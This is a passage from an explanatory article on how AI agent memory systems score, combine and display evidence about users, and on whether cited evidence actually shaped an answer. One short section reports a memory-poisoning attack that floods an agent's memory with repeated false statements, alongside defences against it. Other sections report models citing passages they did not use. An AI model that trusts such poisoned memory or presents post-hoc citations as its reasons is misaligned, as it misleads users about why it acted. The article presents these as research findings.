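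Squaring also lowers the score. A triple with one supporting observation at 0.8 has *A* = 0.8 and *I* = 0, so *R* is 0.64. If the observation is at 0.5, *R* is 0.25. Even if the model's confidences were perfectly calibrated, someone who read *R* as the probability that these beliefs are true would underestimate it. PolyMemDB's evidence panel shows the support-only figure instead. This avoids the squaring, but the figure for Alice is below 50% because of the conflict.

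### Keeping rival conclusions in BeliefMem

PolyMemDB tracks evidence for and against one statement. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps several competing statements to prevent what Liao and colleagues call a self-reinforcing error. Suppose an agent calls an online service, API X, and repeatedly gets no reply. It stores "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. The cause may have been a temporary limit on requests, but the agent has stopped calling API X, so it never finds out whether the service works again. Similarly, if Maya's agent suggests only vegetarian restaurants, her bookings could start to look like a vegetarian's.

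Their system, BeliefMem, would store "API X has failed permanently" and "API X is limiting requests" side by side, each with its own score. A language model extracts the conclusions from an observation and rates how strongly the observation supports each one. A new conclusion enters with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. If later evidence of strength Δ supports it, the score rises by the noisy-OR rule, up to a limit of 0.99:

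$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(1-(1-p_{\text{old}})(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\bigr)$$

For example, evidence of strength 0.5 raises a score of 0.7 to 0.85, and further evidence of the same strength raises it to 0.925. Because of the limit, the system never treats a conclusion as certain. When the agent retrieves an attribute, such as the status of API X, it receives up to four conclusions with their scores.

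The scores of rival conclusions don't have to add up to 1. Liao and colleagues chose this because the list of possible conclusions is open-ended, and adding another shouldn't change the score of one that already has support. They describe the stored values as confidence scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities.

BeliefMem handles contradictions more crudely. When an observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, the system cuts the existing conclusion's score to 0.25, however strong or weak the new evidence is, and archives the old value. A conclusion that 20 observations had brought to 0.99 would fall to 0.25 after one contrary remark, and the new conclusion would start at 0.7 or higher. The older conclusion stays in memory, so the agent can still see and test it.

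Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. LoCoMo's F1 score measures word overlap with a reference answer. With GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem averaged 42.4, compared with 35.2 for Mem0 in the same tests and 41.0 in Mem0's own published results. On ALFWorld, BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks with half of the available memory data and 58.7% with all of it. The best competing system completed 54.0%, and an agent without memory completed 22.4%.

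They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | LoCoMo, F1 | ALFWorld, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| Keeps every conclusion but hides the scores from the agent | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| Never combines new evidence with an existing conclusion | 20.4 | 40.8% |
| Keeps only the most likely conclusion | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| Mem0, for comparison | 35.2 | 39.8% |

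On the household tasks, keeping the alternatives mattered far more than showing their scores, though the scores mattered more on LoCoMo. The version that keeps only one conclusion did much worse than Mem0, which doesn't keep scored alternatives either. Dropping the alternatives seems to hurt this design in particular, so the comparison exaggerates how much ordinary memory systems lose by storing one conclusion.

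Another test came closer to measuring whether the scores track the truth. On 211 LoCoMo questions, Liao and colleagues found that the true conclusion scored higher than its rivals in 88% of cases after evidence had accumulated. This is evidence that the scores rank conclusions well, but they could still all be too high. In a separate test, they planted 102 misleading conclusions in the memory and then supplied a mixture of valid and false observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored only one conclusion each time.

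*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a more direct comparison between two versions of an agent. Both kept the same record of what they had observed, but one also kept a belief about where unseen objects might be. That version consistently made better decisions.

However, the gain may disappear in ordinary conversation. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a system that uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to update the probability of each possible value of an attribute. These probabilities always add up to 1, so support for one value lowers the others. Singh replaced this update with a rule that kept the latest statement, and accuracy did not fall on three LoCoMo conversations, in which people rarely contradict themselves or repeat unreliable information. The update did help on a small benchmark built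 around contradictions and outdated facts, where each observation also had an estimate of its source's reliability. Nous scored 100 on that benchmark, compared with 90 for a language model reading the raw memory and 67 for the latest-statement rule.

### Counting outcomes in STARK

*STARK* (Jain, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code for most of the scoring. The system stores "behavioural signals", such as a user's preferences, goals and constraints. The language model lists the episodes that support a signal and labels each one as a success, a failure, partial or pending. The code then computes an "evidence vector" of four numbers.

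Two of the numbers are simple. The evidence count, *n*, is the number of distinct supporting episodes. The outcome weight, *w*, is the share of resolved episodes in which acting on the signal succeeded, or 0.5 if none has been resolved. The other two are strength, *s*, and confidence, *c*:

$$s = \sigma\bigl(0.7\log_2(1+n) + 0.5\,[w>0.5]\bigr) \qquad\qquad c = \sigma\bigl(0.5\,n - 2\,w(1-w)\bigr)$$

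The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The bracket in the formula for strength is worth 1 if more than half of the outcomes were successes and 0 if not. Working through a few cases shows how the scores behave:

| Supporting episodes | Strength | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 1 success | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.75 | 0.62 |
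| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 10 successes | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Confidence mostly reflects the number of episodes. A signal with ten episodes gets 0.99 even if half of them failed. In a published sample of the text that STARK passes to its model, a preference with one success and one failure has a confidence of 0.62, and so does a constraint learned from one failure. Jain and colleagues chose the constants in the formulas rather than fitting them to data, so there is no reason to expect a fact with a confidence of 0.62 to be right 62% of the time.

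The method lets anyone checking the memory recompute the score from the list of episodes and their outcomes. Because it counts distinct episodes, a remark repeated within one episode counts only once. But a language model still determines which episodes support a signal and whether they succeeded.

STARK ranks signals by *s* × *c* × (0.5 + *w*), so the outcomes affect the ranking more than the confidence. When Jain and colleagues removed the evidence scores, ratings of answers about users' preferences fell from 4.19 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. Ratings of answers about facts fell only from 3.98 to 3.95 on one benchmark and from 4.38 to 4.30 on another. In their eight-week trial, 40 account managers who negotiate with vendors wanted to accept or dismiss the inferred signals themselves rather than have the agent act on them automatically.

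### Checking the scores with users

Unlike those tests, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) compared beliefs' scores with how often such beliefs are true, by asking the people they described. Its General User Model (GUM) reads a person's emails or watches their screen and writes propositions about them, such as "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding". A language model rates its confidence in each proposition from 1 to 10, and the system converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1.

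GUM combines evidence with a model rather than a formula. When a new proposition resembles an old one, the model reads both, along with the observations behind them, and writes a revised proposition with a new score. In one example, two propositions about looking at ice cream recipes, each rated 6, became "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", rated 10. A person could read the model's stated reasons for the change but couldn't recompute the score.

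In the first study, 18 people supplied their last 200 emails. Each judged ten of the full system's propositions, which the researchers chose to cover a range of confidence levels and times. They rated 76% as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence. In the second study, five people ran the system on their computers for five days and rated 79% of a sample of propositions as accurate.

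Shaikh and colleagues measured the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The full system scored 0.17 in the email study and 0.28 in the screen study. In the email study, a version that could not search for related older propositions scored 0.36, so looking up earlier evidence greatly affected this score but hardly changed accuracy. In both studies, most of the error came from confidence scores that were too low. The researchers preferred this because an overconfident system may act on a wrong assumption.

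They describe the scores as well calibrated, but a Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, *Knowing the Store* (2026) reports that rescaling a model's confidence scores in another memory system cut its calibration error from 0.17 to less than 0.02, but a forecast that used the same base rate for every question had no calibration error.

If 76% of GUM's propositions are accurate, giving every proposition a score of 0.76 produces a Brier score of 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. GUM's own Brier score is 0.17, an improvement smaller than the reported margin of 0.03. In the screen study, a constant score of 0.79 would have produced about 0.17, much better than GUM's 0.28. These constants could only be chosen after the accuracy was known, and the samples are small. Still, the figures are only weak evidence that a GUM score is informative as a probability. The highest-scoring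 propositions were all accurate, which suggests that the scores are more useful for deciding which beliefs to check last.

Propositions with high scores can also be wrong. One participant in the email study found an inaccurate proposition with "a decently high confidence rating". GUM had inferred it from a phishing email, which it treated as evidence of the participant's interests.

### One remark counted three times

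PolyMemDB and BeliefMem both use the noisy-OR rule, which is correct only if the observations are independent. Suppose Maya mentions once that she may give up coffee, and the system stores the remark three times, from the original message, a summary of the conversation and a later message that quotes it. If each entry has a confidence of 0.5 and there is no decay, the combined value is:

$$1 - (1-0.5)^3 = 0.875$$

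Maya has provided no new evidence since the first message, so the value should have stayed at 0.5. Even with PolyMemDB's decay factor of 0.8, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.32, the result is about 0.80. Weak evidence accumulates in the same way, so ten supporting observations of 0.1 together reach 0.65 without decay.

The noisy-OR rule also treats a confidence score as the chance that an observation establishes the fact. If a model instead assigns 0.5 because a statement is as likely to be false as true, even three such observations give no reason to believe it, but the rule counts each as a half chance of establishing the fact. Without decay, a supporting observation can never lower P⁺, however weak it is. Decay makes this possible, but only because the new observation moves stronger ones back a place. With λ = 0.8, adding support of 0.1 after a single observation of 0.9 takes P⁺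 from 0.9 to about 0.75.

Many real observations are neither independent nor exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such evidence is worth. In their set-up one source issues three reports, each correct 65% of the time. The reports may share the source's mistakes to a greater or lesser extent, which the researchers measure as the correlation between the reports being correct. When all three agree, they carry this much weight:

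| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent reports | Probability that they are right, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

One remedy is to count each source once, but this discards real evidence when the reports are partly independent. Shao and colleagues gave language models a similar instruction. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it exactly in all 744 test cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave better answers with the instruction when the reports were copies and worse ones when they were independent. The models' prompts also included the correlation. An agent's memory usually doesn't, and the system can't estimate it even roughly unless it has recorded where each entry came from.

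Attackers can also exploit repetition. Singh flooded several simple memory systems with repeated false statements, and the attack succeeded every time. The same attack failed completely against a version of Nous that limited the trust given to an observation according to its source. Judging reliability from the wording did not work as well, because a confidently phrased false statement received a reliability of 0.96. The limit depends on keeping track of the original source when information passes through a trusted one, such as a summary written by the agent. Singh describes this tracking but didn't build it.

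### What provenance semirings add

Database researchers have a method for counting shared evidence once. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes an extension to PostgreSQL, a widely used database, that keeps a formula for each query result. The formula shows which stored records the result depends on and how. One operation combines records that the result needs together, and another combines alternative ways of reaching it. A semiring is a set of values with two operations that follow certain algebraic rules, and formulas of this type are known as provenance semirings.

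In their example, a table lists the staff of an organisation and the cities where they work, and each record has a probability of being correct. A query asks which cities have at least two people. Dave (0.3), Magdalen (1.0) and Nancy (0.8) are in Paris, so the formula for Paris is:

$$(\text{Dave and Magdalen}) \text{ or } (\text{Magdalen and Nancy}) \text{ or } (\text{Dave and Nancy})$$

The three pairs have probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.24. Applying noisy-OR to them gives about 0.89, which is too high because each person appears in two pairs. ProvSQL calculates the probability from the whole formula. Magdalen's record is certain, so Paris qualifies if Dave or Nancy is there, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86.

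The same formula can produce other results if different values are put into it. Replacing the records with whole numbers gives the number of ways to reach the result, which is three for Paris. Replacing them with sets gives the combinations of records that would each be enough to reach it. A memory system could therefore use one stored formula both to compute a probability and to list the supporting evidence, and the two would be consistent.

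If a system recorded that all three observations of Maya's remark about coffee came from the same message, its formula would be "message or message or message", which simplifies to "message" and gives 0.5. PolyMemDB stores its confidences in ProvSQL, and Wang and Lu describe their calculation as an extension of the semiring framework. But their published formula multiplies a separate factor for every observation, so without decay it would still give 0.875.

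Using semirings still requires some assumption of independence. Sen and colleagues assume in their example that the basic records are independent, so two messages repeating the same false rumour would count twice unless someone recorded the connection. Tracking provenance also made queries take about two to three times as long in their tests, and the time needed to compute exact probabilities can grow exponentially with the size of some formulas.

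### Time and position

PolyMemDB's decay depends on an observation's position in the list, not on elapsed time. If Maya mentioned a job five years ago and never again, that observation is still the newest one for its triple and keeps its full weight. But if she makes ten more remarks about a subject in one afternoon, the first remark falls to 11% of its original weight. Opposing and supporting observations share a list, so a new opposing observation also reduces the weight of all the earlier supporting ones.

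Other systems account for the passage of time. In Nous, probabilities move towards an even split as time passes without new evidence. With two possible values and a factor of 0.99 a day, a belief at 0.9 would fall to about 0.72 after 60 days. GUM measures age in days and gives each proposition its own decay rate, because "is eating ice cream" goes out of date faster than "is a PhD student". GUM and BeliefMem use decay only to choose what to retrieve, so a belief can keep a high score for years while becoming less likely to appear in the agent's prompt.

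An expiry date, like those Zep attaches to its triples, represents Maya's "until Easter" better than a probability that falls a little each day. Her abstinence is just as real on the day before Easter as it was on 2 March, and then it ends, which no general rate of decay can represent.

### Confidence from a language model

PolyMemDB, BeliefMem and GUM all start from a language model's own probability estimates. Careful calculation can't correct poor estimates, and the noisy-OR rule can make the errors harder to notice. If a model assigns 0.9 to each of three observations that deserve 0.6, the combined value is 0.999 instead of 0.936, and both look like near certainty on a screen.

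The accuracy of these estimates depends on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for answers and a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always gave a confidence of 90 or more. Those scores averaged about 98, but only about 82% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when other text surrounded it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. If a memory system changes its underlying model, its old and new scores may therefore mean different things.

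Those tests concern answers to questions, but *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents carrying out tasks and found that confidence exceeded the success rate under all three methods tested. The scores were useful for ranking, but they would have to be corrected using actual outcomes before they could be read as probabilities. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) found that a memory system's confidence was off by about 0.11 on average, and by slightly more when the evidence came from several authors.

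*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) estimates the chance that a claim is wrong from the model's confidence and the claim's age, source, consistency with other entries and place in the graph. Its method fits a statistical model to examples where the truth is known, then uses separate data to calibrate the result. A displayed 80% could then mean what most readers would expect. The method requires stored beliefs that somebody has already checked, and Maya would usually have to check the ones about her diet herself.

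## What does an evidence panel show, and is it what the agent used?

The entries listed in an evidence panel can support an answer even if the agent didn't get the answer from them. People who read the panel may assume both that the entries support the answer and that the agent used them.

### One question on PolyMemDB's screen

In one demonstration, Wang and Lu load a long history from LongMemEval, a public test of chat assistants' memory. PolyMemDB turns its 48 sessions into a memory graph of 229 entities and 221 relationships. The user then asks what percentage discount they got on a book by their favourite author. The screen presents the result in six parts:

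1. The question.
2. The answer, 20%.
3. A reasoning chain, which sets out how the language model arrived at the answer.
4. The evidence panel, with the triples that support the answer, the observations attached to each triple, and the support-only probability.
5. A small drawing of the matched entities and the relations between them.
6. The raw text of the conversations.

This order leads from the conclusion back to the source. Readers can stop at the triples if they are in a hurry, or go on to the conversation if they have doubts. The small drawing leaves out most of the graph, which has little to do with one book. The full graph has fewer relationships than entities, so it must consist of at least eight disconnected pieces.

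The answer depends on who the favourite author is, which of that author's books the user bought, and what the discount was. If the 20% discount applied to a different book, the answer could be wrong even though every observation in the panel is real. PolyMemDB computes its probabilities for single triples, so they don't measure how likely the whole chain of facts is to be correct. If an answer needs three independent facts and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three are true is about 0.73.

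To find an answer, PolyMemDB tries the graph first, then a vector search over stored facts, and finally the raw text. Wang and Lu present the panel as a demonstration that the answer is not a hallucination, but if the answer came from the raw text, the model may not have read the triple that supports it. When they describe the screen, they don't mention anything that shows which search succeeded.

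### What a person needs to check a claim

The ways memories go wrong suggest what a panel should contain. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,079 candidate memories, each with a user's judgement on whether the system should store it. Users rejected 300, or 28%. The most common problem was a false memory (108 cases), followed by a conclusion that went beyond the evidence (55). Others were too broad or too narrow (33), out of date (17) or about the wrong person (15). In the paper's opening example, which is close to Maya's, someone asks for a restaurant for a colleague who doesn't eat meat, and the agent stores that the user is a strict vegetarian.

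| What the panel shows | What it helps a person notice | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| The original words | The system concluded more than the user said | She wrote that she was off meat, not that she was vegetarian |
| The date | The belief may have expired | The message is from 2 March, before Easter |
| The speaker, and the person described | The fact belongs to someone else, or the agent said it first | Her sister is the vegetarian |
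| The derivation steps | A summary or calculation introduced the error | A summary dropped "until Easter" |
| Opposing evidence | The visible support is one-sided | She said that fish was fine for her |
| Revisions | The entry has changed since the agent used it | It may have read differently on 28 March |

PolyMemDB covers much of this by keeping dated observations for and against each triple. In a second demonstration, a map's time selector narrows the places in a long conversation to the five Italian cities in a graduation trip.

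Opposing evidence is the hardest part to show, because the system must first recognise that it conflicts with the answer. If the system stores Maya's remark about fish under a new triple, "Maya, eats, fish", the remark won't appear among the observations for "Maya, is, vegetarian". A panel that lists only the triples supporting an answer would then omit the remark, which is the best reason to doubt the answer.

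### Labelled evidence in Confidence Reasoning Graphs

Two designs from 2026 give the evidence more structure. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) examines the record of an agent's actions afterwards to estimate whether it completed its task. A language model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims that must all be true. It then picks events from the record and links each one to a claim with the label "supported", "undermined" or "unverified".

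In their example, an agent has to repair a function that skips the last number in a list. One of the smaller claims is that the repaired loop processes each number exactly once. Step 14 supports it, because the agent runs the function and gets the expected result. In steps 20 to 25, the agent gives up on the project's own tests because it can't install a program they need, so these steps leave the claim unverified. This third label matters because agents often stop without confirming that an action worked. A memory panel could use it for a belief the agent inferred but never checked with Maya.

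A language model then gives each of the smallest claims a confidence score, and the system multiplies the scores. For example, five claims at 0.9 give an overall confidence of 0.59. Like the noisy-OR rule, this assumes independence. If the claims tend to be true or false together, the product will usually be too low.

King and colleagues tested the method on the work of three agent models. The table compares it with asking for a confidence score directly, with Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge for both. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the success rate. Ranking is the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

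| Benchmark | Runs | Success rate | Calibration error, asking directly | Calibration error, with graph | Ranking, asking directly | Ranking, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 900 | 73% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business workflows) | 975 | 39% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks that call for special skills) | 219 | 49% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

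The graph greatly reduced overconfidence but hardly helped distinguish successes from failures. On 304 software repairs by Claude Code, it reduced calibration error from 0.19 to 0.11, but the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.54. A person using these scores would know better how often the agent fails, but not which runs to inspect.

In a separate test on 495 runs, the system had a calibration error of 0.10 when it scored the graph's claims separately and multiplied the scores, compared with 0.35 for a model that saw the graph but gave a single overall score. Multiplication lowers scores, which helps when a model is overconfident, but King and colleagues report that the gains remain after standard rescaling. Each estimate cost 4 to 7 cents.

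A reader can trace a low overall score to the weak claim that lowered it, and then to the steps cited for that claim. These steps help explain the score, because the scoring model read them, but they don't explain why the agent acted as it did. The judging model chose them after the agent had finished, and the method can't recover relevant evidence that this model missed.

### Claims tied to calculations in VeriGraph

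In *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent builds the evidence graph while it works. It analyses data by writing code, and the system automatically records which values each calculation used. To state a finding, the agent must use an operation called "bind" to attach a sentence to a value in the program. To draw a further conclusion, it uses "infer", naming the earlier statements it builds on and giving a reason. Finally, the agent selects the statements for its answer, and the system keeps everything that leads to them.

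Suppose the user in PolyMemDB's example had said only that the book normally cost $30 and that they paid $24. No message would contain the figure 20%. A record in VeriGraph's style would link the two prices to the calculation 1 − 24/30, which anyone could rerun, and link the result to the sentence "The discount was 20%".

Binding guarantees that a value exists, but Jin and colleagues note that an agent could still attach a misleading description to it. In the book example, the agent could calculate the discount correctly and attribute it to the wrong author. The link would at least show a reader where to check.

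VeriGraph's 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7 overall on about 1,500 questions from four data-analysis benchmarks. The best competitor, Claude Opus 4.5 with a Python tool, scored 73.2. The evaluation also measured a grounding rate, the percentage of statements in an answer that a language model could recover from the evidence the system had exposed. VeriGraph's rate was 87.6%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.4, the highest among the competitors, and 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

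A high grounding rate doesn't mean the answers are good. When Jin and colleagues left out the training on complete tasks, the grounding rate rose to 95.0%, but the overall score fell to 37.8 and the system often failed to answer the question.

Neither design has been tested on beliefs about a user. VeriGraph's approach would suit questions with a computable answer, such as how often Maya ordered fish last month. No calculation leads from her messages to "Maya is vegetarian", so that belief needs labelled evidence and someone's judgement. VeriGraph ties the evidence more closely to the answer, since a statement can't enter the answer without a link. But the reason given in an "infer" step is still the model's own account of its thinking, and that account may not be accurate.

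### Correct citations and faithful citations

Most research on whether a model used the evidence it displays concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives passages from a search and cites them in its answer. An agent that retrieves memories before replying works similarly, but the citation experiments below used public questions, so their percentages may not apply to personal memories.

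*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. A model may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then search for a passage that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalisation, and the resulting citation is correct but not faithful.

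Maya's agent might recommend a Thai restaurant because it is the best-known place in town, then cite her liking for Thai food as the reason. The citation would still help her judge whether the restaurant suits her, but it would mislead her if she wanted different recommendations, because the agent would still recommend the restaurant after she deleted the entry about Thai food.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources. They copied a few words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that statement, then asked the question again. Among the answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was picked at random from elsewhere. It did so 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when it had already cited the passage for something else.

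*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the experiment with a control that adds no words. The control shows that figures like the 55% are hard to interpret. In Khan and Bhuyan's runs, a smaller model (Qwen2.5-7B) cited such passages in 79% to 90% of cases after the change, but it had cited all of them before, because the researchers had selected only passages it cited.

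The test is sounder for passages that the model had not cited before. Adding the words led the model to cite these passages in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 3% on a set about web pages. In one case, the model correctly stated that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

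They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully by a clear margin. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests a reason for such errors. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which affected the decision to cite. Much of the decision depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the model may choose a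 citation through a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. They studied only one small model, so larger ones may work differently.

An evidence panel is more reliable as a record of what the model received than as a list of reasons the model chose. The system can log every entry it put in the prompt without querying the model, but the log would also include entries that had no effect on the answer.

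### Changing the evidence and asking again

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on a piece of evidence is to change the evidence and ask again. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) does this with facts such as dates. If the answer and the retrieved passages both contain 1982, the researchers replace it throughout the passages with a false year. If the model then gives the false year, it is following the passages, but if it still answers 1982, it is using what it learned in training.

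Abbas and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 800 questions each. Among the answers they could classify, the share from parametric knowledge rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% in the largest, and was 15.7% in the Llama model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the statements from parametric knowledge carried a citation, about the same share as statements from the passages, so a reader could not have told the two apart by looking for missing citations.

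Another common check is to ask a separate model whether the cited passage supports the statement. This did no better than chance at finding the statements that came from parametric knowledge, even though the passages contradicted them. The researchers had removed the correct year from every passage.

The results depend on how the researchers alter the evidence. When they moved a date by 2 to 5 years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, the figure was 16.3%, presumably because the new date was less believable. An early version of the experiment changed the passages but not their titles, which still contained the right year. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included both the false year and the true one, with a note that the source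 seemed wrong.

Changing a fact also creates a conflict between the passages and the model's own answer that is absent in normal use. The 7-billion-parameter model could answer 220 of the questions without any passages, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. The experiment shows which source determines the answer when the two disagree, but it can't establish which one the model relies on when the original passages agree with the answer it would give without them.

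### Removing a memory

A developer can apply the same idea to Maya's memory by removing an entry. Suppose the agent recommended only vegetarian restaurants on 28 March. The developer needs the question, the full prompt from that day and the model's settings. They delete "Maya is vegetarian" from the prompt and run the question several times. They also run the original prompt several times, because replies can vary even when nothing has changed. If steakhouses appear only without the entry, the entry affected the recommendation.

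If the developer deletes the entry from the store, a system that always retrieves five memories will retrieve another in its place. The reply might then change because of the new memory rather than the missing one. Deleting the entry from the saved prompt avoids this problem.

The test can miss entries that really matter when the memory contains duplicates. Suppose it has both "Maya is vegetarian" and "Maya avoids meat", and either is enough to exclude steakhouses:

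| Entries in the prompt | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both | Vegetarian restaurants |
| Only "Maya is vegetarian" | Vegetarian restaurants |
| Only "Maya avoids meat" | Vegetarian restaurants |
| Neither | Includes steakhouses |

Removing either entry alone changes nothing, so a panel based on single removals would mark both as irrelevant. Their effect appears only when both are removed.

Whole sections of a memory can overlap in the same way. *RecMem* (2026) describes a system that stores raw exchanges, summaries of episodes and separate facts. Removing the episode summaries lowered its score only from 81.1 to 79.9, because the facts partly covered the same information. Removing the facts instead lowered the score to 70.6, because the summaries leave out many details.

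Abbas and colleagues found that methods based on deletion were weak at identifying where a statement came from. One reason is that a model can fall back on what it learned in training, which nobody can delete for a test. This should be less of a problem for Maya's diet, because the model learned nothing about her in training. If a developer removes every entry the model could use to work out her diet, the reply should change.

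Developers can handle duplicates by removing groups of related entries, or by changing all the copies at once. For example, they could replace "meat" with "dairy" wherever it describes Maya's diet and check whether the agent starts to avoid cheese. Testing every possible group soon becomes impractical, so MemLens uses a sample. Developers must also recognise which entries overlap, and a message about cooking lentils may not look like a duplicate of "Maya avoids meat".

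Past records can't replace these experiments. Some systems estimate how useful each memory is from logs that record which memories the agent retrieved and whether it succeeded. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that if the agent always retrieves the same number of memories, even an unlimited log can't determine the value of any memory.

In the simplest case, expected success is a baseline plus the value of each retrieved memory. Suppose an agent always retrieves five memories. Adding 0.1 to every memory's value and subtracting 0.5 from the baseline would give the same predictions, so the log can't show which values are right. It also can't separate the effects of two memories that the agent always retrieves together. A program will still produce a value for each memory, and a dashboard could display it as if the data supported it.

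Behnam examined 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found that none of them determined the value of any memory. Varying the number of memories retrieved, and including relevant ones that the agent seldom uses, allows more of these values to be determined from the log. On a shared store built from the HotpotQA benchmark, this raised the share of memories with a determinable value from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points there and rose by 2.7 on LoCoMo. A memory's value here is its average usefulness over many tasks, so it would not explain the restaurant recommendation of 28 March.

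ConMem runs a removal test before the system stores a memory. It generates one future request where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where using it would be a mistake. It then compares answers with and without the memory. A panel could show Maya these predictions, for instance that storing the memory would remove steakhouses from her birthday suggestions. She could judge that more easily than a probability.

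ConMem's storage decisions matched users' decisions 75.2% of the time. Storing everything would have matched 72.2%, so the gain in accuracy was small, but ConMem was better at identifying memories that users didn't want. The test supplies only the new memory, which avoids duplicates but doesn't show what effect that memory would have alongside the others in the store.

These tests require extra runs, so they are hard to do while someone waits for a reply. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), existing methods for tracing an agent's behaviour to its inputs work offline or after the event. A panel could run the tests only when someone requests them for a particular answer.

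Users of commercial products have even less control over test conditions. Maya can delete an entry and repeat her question, but the information may survive in an old chat or a connected app. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (CJR, 2026), an article in a journalism magazine, reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that deleted memories sometimes resurfaced. So if the reply stays the same, Maya can't conclude that the deleted information was irrelevant.

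### TalkTuner and guesses that no list contains

Even if Maya deleted every stored entry, the model would still form impressions of her from the current conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that displays some of these impressions. TalkTuner reads them from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

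The researchers worked with an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, and four user characteristics: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users with specified characteristics. For each characteristic, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the characteristic from the activations. On synthetic conversations held back for testing, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

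TalkTuner shows the model's top guess for each user characteristic beside the chat, with its confidence as a percentage. The guesses start as "unknown" and change as the conversation continues. A user can fix a characteristic at 0% or 100%, and the system then alters the model's activations and rewrites the reply. In one example, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

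Nineteen people used the prototype to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They tried an ordinary chat, a chat with the dashboard, and a chat where they could also change the guesses shown on the dashboard. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology.

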